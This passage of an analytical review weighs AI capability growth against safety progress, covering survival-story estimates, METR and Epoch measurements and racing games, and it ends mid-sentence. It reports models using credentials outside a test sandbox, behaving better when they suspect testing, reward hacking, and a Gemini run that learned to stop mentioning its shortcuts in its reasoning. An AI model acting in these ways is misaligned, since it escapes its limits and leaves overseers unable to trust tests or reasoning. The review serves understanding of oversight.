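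Richards and colleagues say that less intelligent species have often wiped out more intelligent ones, so intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. Their example is the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants is believed to have changed the atmosphere and helped to cause a mass extinction. But the plants did this without having a plan or being given weapons. If anything, the example suggests that a growing industry of machines could be dangerous without being especially clever.

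Sienicki and Sienicki describe several barriers between a dangerous capability and an irreversible loss. The system may lack the permissions it would need. Testers may find the problem, and the developer may decide not to release the system. If a released system goes wrong, people may contain or stop it, and if they fail, the survivors may recover. Any one of these barriers could prevent irreversible loss if it works against the particular failure and in time.

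However, barriers that look separate may depend on the same people or equipment. A human supervisor needs enough information to recognise a problem, time to act and the authority to refuse. An off switch helps only if somebody knows which system to switch off and whether hospitals can manage without it. Institutions may adapt, as they did for aviation and nuclear power, but Sienicki and Sienicki note that institutions can improve and still fall behind. The premise that nothing else will contain a failure is too strong as a general prediction. It is more believable that one failure among many would go uncontained, after people have come to depend over years on the systems they might need to turn off.

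### Four survival stories

Most arguments about AI risk ask how humanity might be destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn the question round and ask anyone who expects to survive to explain how. They describe four possible "survival stories":

| Story | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science of very powerful AI proves too hard | Progress, money and talent all point the other way |
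| Cultural plateau | People ban AI that could destroy them | Rivals gain if they carry on |
| Alignment | Very powerful AI has no wish to destroy us | It may compete with us for resources and resist control |
| Oversight | People detect and disable any AI that does | Fallible safeguards have to work for thousands of years |

Both plateaus stop AI from reaching the dangerous level. Alignment and oversight supply the safety that it requires when it gets there.

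A ban might follow an accident, as the end of passenger airships followed the Hindenburg disaster. The accident would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on something engineers could easily fix. Large accidents are less likely than small ones, and even large death tolls don't always lead to bans. Cars, for example, kill more than a million people a year and are still legal. The ban would also have to last for a thousand years, which no earlier ban prompted by an accident has had to do.

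Alignment is less demanding than it seems, because we can survive a morally imperfect AI as long as it has no reason to destroy us.

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. By doom they mean extinction, near-extinction or a loss of human autonomy within a few thousand years.

| Point of view | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of doom |
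|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

Someone who gives each story a chance of between 5 and 25 per cent should put the probability of doom between 32 and 81 per cent. (The paper gives the lower figure as 24, apparently by mistake.) To put doom below 1 per cent, someone who thinks the four stories equally likely would have to give each a chance of about 68 per cent.

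The method makes people state their assumptions, but the result depends on how many stories they count. Adding recovery after a disaster as a fifth story, with the same even chance, cuts the moderate optimist's estimate from 6 per cent to 3. Sceptics can lower the estimate further by listing many more barriers to disaster, and pessimists can raise it by merging several stories into one. The chances are also hard to judge separately. If alignment has failed because systems learned to deceive their testers, the same deception will probably weaken oversight too. The estimate also covers several thousand years, so it is of little use for judging the risk over the next twenty.

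The stories also have different policy implications. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety measure stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same measure and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, people might have banned the technology in time.

### The climb to Armageddon

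Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, turn that thought into an argument against safety measures in general. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet from the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher and have a worse fall. The argument about AI has the same form:

1. A serious failure will happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
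3. Safety measures let AI become more powerful before it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse.

Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill all eight billion. A safety measure that replaced a certain early failure with even a one-in-100,000 chance of a late one would lead to more deaths on average. To be worth having, the measure would need to bring that chance below about one in 800,000.

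Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists say that safety may improve fast enough to prevent the failure. Mitigators want to limit the damage if it happens. Holists object to considering only the first failure.

Proponents of the argument answer optimists that every safeguard depends on fallible people or devices. They also argue that precision gets harder as the target shrinks, so that hitting a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting a board ten times its size, while doing damage needs no such accuracy. Even if AI helps with safety, they say, danger will sometimes get ahead. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make a catastrophe certain. For example, if the annual risk of catastrophe starts at 2 per cent and halves every five years, the total risk never exceeds about 18 per cent.

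They think nets have the same weaknesses as other safeguards, and that repairing damage is often harder than causing it. But they accept that some measures differ from chalk. For example, the climber could use handles fixed to the rock both to get higher and to slow her fall. Limits on what an AI system can access similarly reduce the damage when it fails.

The holists' reply does the most harm to the argument, because a small early failure is a blessing only if people respond by climbing no further. Suppose safety measures would reduce the chance of a final catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent. Without them there will be an early accident, which has a chance q of persuading everyone to stop for good. The final risk without safety measures is then

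30% × (1 − q)

and it is below 20 per cent only if q is more than a third. The people who die in the early accident count against it as well. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That doesn't follow if all the small falls come before the same large one.

Critics of safety work have a better point about funding. If AI seems safe, it will attract more money, and dangerous AI may arrive sooner. Their objection therefore applies mainly to safety work that helps companies sell AI systems but doesn't make those systems much easier to stop.

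### Power in obedient hands

Nielsen thinks a great deal of alignment research is of this kind, because training an AI to do what customers want makes it a better product, which speeds up the whole field. His deeper objection is that alignment addresses only part of the danger. If AI rapidly increases our understanding of nature, it will make destructive technologies easier to find, even if every system obeys. He treats an AI that escapes human control as a special case of this problem.

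Nielsen's example of a hidden danger is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. Its designers were excellent scientists, but they expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would do nothing. He fears that AI may find a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could end humanity, much sooner than people would have found it without AI.

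An AI system can refuse to help with such a recipe, but people may be able to train it not to refuse. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to give much more help with dangerous biology. Military laboratories may want models without restrictions anyway. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making matches safe. Societies control fire through better building materials, inspections, alarms and fire brigades rather than through better matches, and the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on these measures by 2014.

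In a 2025 essay, Nielsen considers what he calls the best sceptical response, that safety and capability develop together. People usually notice a new danger while it is still small and deal with it, as they did with ozone depletion. He accepts that this will work well in the short term but doubts it will keep working if AI makes discoveries much faster than institutions can respond, since the defences may need new laws, new buildings or the cooperation of most of the world.

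Nielsen goes too far when he calls powerful and stably aligned AI an oxymoron. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can make it refuse requests and report the people who make them, which a match can't do. Comparing AI to a match is much fairer for models that anyone can download and alter. We also don't know that faster science favours attackers. The same AI might design a vaccine in days or find the weak points in a city's defences before an enemy does. Whether those benefits arrive in time depends heavily on how quickly people can use them.

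He is right, though, that obedient systems would not be enough. The safety required has to include defences outside the AI.

### Whether the danger would ever pass

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will reach safety once its wisdom catches up with its power. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) objects that neither of them explains what this wisdom would be, why we should expect it to increase greatly, or how it would make us safe. In a later version, *High risk, low reward*, he repeats that the argument is "thin on details".

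The details matter because the risk has to fall a very long way. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, forever. Humanity would then have only four more centuries on average, and anyone who saved it from one disaster would leave it to face the next. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth, in centuries of human life, to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, if the danger eventually passes.

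| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 20 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Saving humanity now has enormous value for the distant future only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is tiny. This is an objection to claims about how much reducing the risk is worth, but it isn't evidence that the risk is small. Even if we ignore future generations, lowering the chance of extinction from 20 to 18 per cent would save, on average, 160 million of the eight billion people alive today.

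Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a steep fall in risk. One is that a united humanity would care about everyone's survival, not just one nation's. China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so unity would increase the number of people at stake less than sevenfold for them, and only twentyfold for a country with 5 per cent. Another is that settling other planets would protect us. It would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, which Ord thinks have about a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, but would do much less about the human-made dangers that account for nearly all of the one in six total risk he estimates.

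The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more precisely that as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, this spending can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the risks that worry most pessimists come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect one towards it. And societies may spend far less on safety than they should, because each country would prefer the others to pay.

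He leaves aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a system that could manage every other threat. This possibility matters most to the argument about AI. Superintelligence could raise the hazard for a few decades and then keep it low for as long as the superintelligence lasted. But a risk of 0.1 per cent per century is about one in 100,000 per year, which is one two-thousandth of the 2 per cent used earlier. An AI that held all the other dangers down to that level would have to be at least that safe itself.

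## Measuring capability growth against safety progress

The local claim depends on safety falling short when AI becomes dangerous. Nobody can observe that moment in advance, but researchers measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Nearly all the capability figures for 2025 and 2026 are rising. The safety figures are fewer and mixed, partly because AI systems have become better at noticing when they are being tested.

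### Tasks measured in human hours

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long people need to do it. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times those who succeed. AI systems then try each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

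P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance that a system completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR reports h, the time horizon, which is the length of task that the system completes half the time.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the time for which a system can work alone. Systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A system with a 40-hour horizon also can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. The people METR timed were as new to each task as a freelancer would be, and a computer could check their answers. Most jobs depend on background knowledge, and the work can't be checked automatically.

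On the set of 228 tasks that METR introduced in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes when it came out in March 2023. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached five hours and twenty minutes. The growth rate depends on where you start counting:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
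| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last row comes from a new set of tests with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Because the tasks are different, the longer doubling time in that row doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed since January.

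The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that should take people at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks.

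*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, carrying the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler also warns that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. Outsiders can't check this without more data.

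Multiplying task length by the same factor also does not always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 26 systems and found that 30-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between 2023 and 2025 was easier to achieve than it looked, while the growth since then has come in the range where longer tasks are harder.

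A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard where a mistake could do serious damage. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles (b = 1), a system with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours completes 80 per cent of ten-hour tasks, but reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks could make the estimate useless.

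### An index built from many tests

Most tests of AI become useless within one to three years, because the best systems start getting nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI deals with this by joining many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each test it fits a curve of the form

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the capability of the system, D is the difficulty of the test, and s is how sharply the test separates weaker systems from stronger ones. Because the tests overlap, Epoch can compare a system from 2023 with one from 2026 even if they never took the same test. A value means nothing on its own, Epoch AI explains, but a ten-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

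Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering, the top score on the index has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Models without that training have gained 6 points a year, by Epoch AI's count.

Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, on which its models' scores have risen faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November 2026, a rise of about 22 points a year. Lifland (2026) points out in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that an unreleased model has already reached 186.3. Anthropic tests its models in the best configuration it has, so this rate is not directly comparable with Epoch's 14 points a year.

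METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used this internal index, among other evidence, to estimate whether progress at Anthropic is speeding up. Progress between October 2025 and October 2026 was about twice as fast as before, and METR thinks AI's contribution to the research is probably the main reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't examine most of the case for this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

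In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Capability grows through better algorithms and more computing power. AI hasn't sped up the growth in computing power, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to do four to nine times as much work. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research moves faster, so Cotra guesses that the figure is about ten times today. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra's guess rests on a very simple model of research. Cotra works for METR but took no part in the assessment and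 saw only the public version.

### New problems and open-ended work

ARC-AGI-3 is a test that puts an AI system in small interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The test is meant to reward learning over memory. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

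AI has improved more slowly at work that computers cannot grade. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

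An AI that is weak at open-ended judgement may still be dangerous, because some harmful tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, have checkable answers. But weak judgement probably limits how much research people can hand over to AI, including safety research, where good answers are hard to recognise.

### Kaplan's account of where progress comes from

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve showing how his company's models had improved in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with a curve for his own company's models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after this first stage, and that a lower loss is better. This measure doesn't include the effects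 of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and behaving well.

Loss therefore misses much of what users notice. The figures below for OpenAI's models appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column uses Anthropic's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
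|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 look identical by loss but differ by more than 15 points on Epoch's capability index, about a year's progress on its trend. A ranking of GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5 and o3 by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, though o3 is far more capable. A developer facing a limit on loss could also make its models' loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look worse on a broad capability index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

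Kaplan also discloses that recent growth in capability has come mainly from better algorithms, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another contributor to that discussion points out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Computing power still matters a great deal for experiments and for producing training data, but the size of a single training run no longer shows how capable the resulting model is.

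This weakens one of the few measures that safety institutions had settled on. California's and New York's safety laws both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define frontier models. When Kaplan's figures came out, some models that advanced the frontier were already below that threshold. Anthropic has wanted it lowered to 10²⁵ since June.

### Safety results in both directions

Some of the most encouraging safety results come from tests of whether a model stays within limits. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios and its successor, Mythos 5.2, in 3.1 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

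Nearly all of that improvement had come by Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 3.3 per cent. The fall between two models is also much harder to interpret if one suspects a test more often than the other, and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Suppose a model always behaves when it suspects a test, and suspects one in 90 per cent of scenarios. A measured rate of 3.1 per cent would then mean that it broke the rules in 31 per cent of the scenarios it took to be real, which is close to Mythos 5's score. No evidence shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but the test alone can't rule it out, and Anthropic accepts that more suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

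Kaplan reports another favourable result, with the same weakness. Four Claude models went through the same later stages of training but started from pretrained models of increasing strength. An automated audit then scored each for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

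Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable pretrained model draws better general lessons from alignment training. If so, one kind of capability growth helps safety. But he calls the evidence preliminary, and according to 机器之心, Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. Four models are a small sample, and they are different sizes from one family, so the audit doesn't show a trend over time.

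Anthropic's data suggest that one source of capability growth improves alignment, but that reinforcement learning, which produced much of the growth after 2024, can damage it. The company trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, each with its own way of awarding points. A model that finds a flaw in the scoring can learn to chase points instead of doing the task, and intense training strengthens the habit. Kaplan links some recent misbehaviour to tasks with such flaws.

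*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The model had partly learned not to mention its shortcuts, so anybody reading only its reasoning would have mistaken the fall for a success.

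The accident happened in one run, and Google found and published it, which counts in favour of the company's checks. Google also cites it as an example of why it normally avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. But the case shows that a safety figure can improve while what it is meant to measure gets worse, and that a developer tracking only that figure would never find out.

People and other AI systems can read a model's written reasoning to find out what the model intends. According to 机器之心, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its reasoning when asked to. Kaplan replies that the models doing the monitoring can improve too. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) concludes that frontier models are becoming harder to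 oversee.

Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz tentatively agrees, but objects that such ratings rest on a general impression of many test results. In a related decision days after METR's estimate, Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz strongly disputes this. Cotra also thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors only that it might do so imminently.

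### Grades, papers and people

Outside reviewers have also tried to assess whole companies instead of single models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than today's.

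The best overall grade had also been a C+ in July 2025, so the index showed little change at the top while the time horizons METR measures kept doubling. But the index grades policies and disclosures as well as results, so a company could raise its grade by publishing a document it already had. An organisation with different priorities might also grade the same companies differently.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, records progress in written policy. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the most serious risks. But the report also warns that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities might go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2 came nine months later and fit that warning.

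Figures for how much of the field's effort goes into safety are poor. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that about 2 per cent of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. The number of safety articles grew by 315 per cent over that period, or about a third each year. Companies do much of the relevant work without publishing it, so safety's true share of the effort could be higher or lower. The count also predates the present generation of models.

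Developers rarely disclose what they spend on safety, and no agreed rule separates it from spending on better products. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also gives a first snapshot of its own figures. If several companies published comparable figures, outsiders could at least follow the balance of effort between capability and safety from year to year.

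More effort on safety would not necessarily make AI safer. A thousand papers might make no progress on the central problem, while one good idea might solve part of it with little effort. As Nielsen argues, some alignment work also makes AI systems more useful, so the same money could count towards both safety and capability.

### Why the curves cannot be subtracted

The shape of the capability curve, and so the apparent gap between capability and safety, depends on the choice of scale. METR's horizon doubles every few months, so it curves sharply upward on an ordinary graph. Epoch's index rises in a straight line over much of the same period and for many of the same models. Both are fair summaries, but someone who compares the horizon with a slowly improving safety score will see the gap widen faster and faster, while someone who uses the index may see two straight lines.

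Ratios are no better. The rate of out-of-bounds access fell about thirteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, while METR's latest trend implies a tenfold rise in the horizon over a year. By that comparison, safety is winning. But fewer mistakes per scenario say little about total danger if people give the model more work or more power. A common unit would have to be something like expected harm:

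expected harm = n × p × s

where n is how often a system could cause harm, p is the chance that it does so each time, and s is the average damage. If p falls thirteenfold and n rises thirteenfold, the number of incidents stays the same, and the harm grows if each incident is worse. Developers can measure p in tests, though suspicion of being tested may distort it. They know roughly how much people use their systems. For the worst outcomes, s is a guess, and it dominates the total.

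The safety that a given capability requires is just as hard to measure. Anthropic's tests for biological risk come closest to doing so. Specialists worked with Mythos 5.2 on problems chosen to resemble dangerous ones, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results produced with Opus 5.5. Yet no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its next safety threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Without that number, the rise from 8.4 to 15 days shows that more safety is required, but not how close anybody is to falling short.

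Many safety tests largely measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary capability tests and found that a single underlying factor explained about three quarters of the variation. They then compared scores on each safety test with that factor. For TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the correlation was about 0.8. A laboratory could therefore report progress on "truthfulness" just by training a larger model.

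Other safety tests did not follow this pattern. Resistance to users who adapt their attacks until one works was only weakly related to capability. Knowledge useful for making weapons increased with capability, so more capable models were less safe on that measure. The researchers recommended judging safety work by improvements that greater capability alone would not produce.

Their objection doesn't make a correlated test worthless. If capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, people who use them are better off, whatever the cause. But such a test can't show that safety research is keeping up. One way to separate the two is to write

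safety score = A + B × capability + R

and look at R, the part that capability doesn't predict. A positive B means that a problem tends to shrink as models improve, and a negative B means that researchers have to run just to stand still.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) separated honesty from accuracy by first finding out what a model believed and then pressing it to say something else. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, a difference that scoring accuracy alone would have missed.

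Kaplan's four misalignment scores improve with the strength of the pretrained model, so B appears to be favourable. Alignment may come more easily to better models, or better models may be better at working out what an auditor wants to see, in which case the audit partly measures capability. In 2024 the worry was that laboratories would relabel capability as safety. By 2026 a capable model could cause the same confusion without anybody meaning to mislead.

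### Which versions of the claim the data support

Capability is growing quickly on every broad measure, and METR's assessment suggests that growth at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. The evidence for rapid growth is solid except in open-ended judgement, where it is thinner and the models lag. Whether capability is outrunning safety also depends on how fast safety is progressing.

There is little evidence that each generation of AI behaves worse than the last. Mythos 5.2 went out of bounds far less often than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's larger models did better than its smaller ones in the same audit. These results don't show decline, even with a generous allowance for the possibility that models may have behaved better because they suspected a test. But almost all of the results come from Anthropic, which trained the models and chose the tests.

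The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that people's ability to check AI systems is falling behind what the systems can do. METR ran out of long tasks in early 2026 and had to build a new set. Models increasingly identify situations as possible tests, Google's training error shows how a model's output can stop mentioning what the model does, and written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide. These findings come from different organisations using different methods, so a flaw in one wouldn't invalidate the others. They mean that a reassuring result is weaker evidence now than it would have been in 2024.

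Institutions also appear to be falling behind capability growth, though nobody has a good measure of their speed. The clearest example is the legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which was meant to cover frontier models, but some already fall below it. However, more companies now have written safety frameworks, and Anthropic let METR examine its research closely, although it then redacted most of the important material.

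The data don't show whether the overall gap between capability and safety is growing or shrinking. Determining that would require knowing how much safety Mythos 5.2 needs, and there is no agreed threshold for danger to compare with the 15 working days in Anthropic's biology test.

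## Whether the gap can be closed in time

Capability and safety have no common unit, so nobody can say how wide the gap between them is or when it might close. The factors that widen or narrow it are easier to identify. Competition widens the gap by rewarding developers who skip precautions. AI may do some of the missing safety work, though it may do even more capability work. People can also slow capability growth, if they find a way to do so without letting less careful developers take the lead.

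### Racing to be first

A company that spends an extra month testing its model gives its rivals a month to overtake it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a game in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

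| Result | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It builds a safe AI first | 1 |
| A rival builds a safe AI first | 1 − e |
| The winner causes a disaster | 0 |

Here e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters. When it is small, the teams are so close in skill that dropping precautions can easily decide the race.

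Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, and any larger cut leaves the team worse off, so both teams stay safe and there is no disaster.

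If each team learns its own capability, a weak team knows it will probably lose a careful race, so it takes more risk. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its capability, and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If the teams also know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin matters. With a lead of Δ, the leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions and taking first place. When e = 1, a leader who is 0.25 ahead keeps only 25 per cent safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

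The formulas give these risks for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make things worse here, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does knowledge. Ignorance is safest in every row, although the bottom row shows that when skill matters little and enmity is low, knowing every team's position can be safer than knowing only your own.

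In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to ignorant, because nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so the right-hand column is probably closest to today's race. But the game is too simple to use as a forecast. It has one winner and one moment of decision, and it treats safety only as a disadvantage, though safer products often sell better.

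Information about rivals' progress can make an unregulated race more dangerous, but an agreement to stop racing would also need it, so the danger does not by itself mean that laboratories should hide their progress. Suppose that two teams with an enmity of 0.5 are 0.25 apart and know it. The leader keeps a safety level of 0.5, so its expected payoff is 0.5 and its rival's is 0.25. If both could make an enforceable promise of complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.5. But they could enforce that promise only if each side could check what the other was doing.

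At an enmity of 1 the weaker team gets nothing either way, so it has no reason to sign. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests a deal that would give it one. The United States and China could agree, before either knows who will build superintelligence, that the winner will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the resulting power and wealth to a 20 per cent chance of all of it, so this is another case where not knowing who is ahead makes people safer. The two countries have to make the deal early and find a way to enforce it, because the winner gains nothing from it after winning.

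### Whether AI can do the safety work

AI companies hope their systems will do much of the safety research, and they already use them heavily for capability research. Constantin (2026) reported in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that in September 2026 OpenAI counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a person. The Decoder reported that Anthropic said Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach.

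The same AI could speed up the two kinds of research by very different amounts. If AI can do a share f of the work k times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

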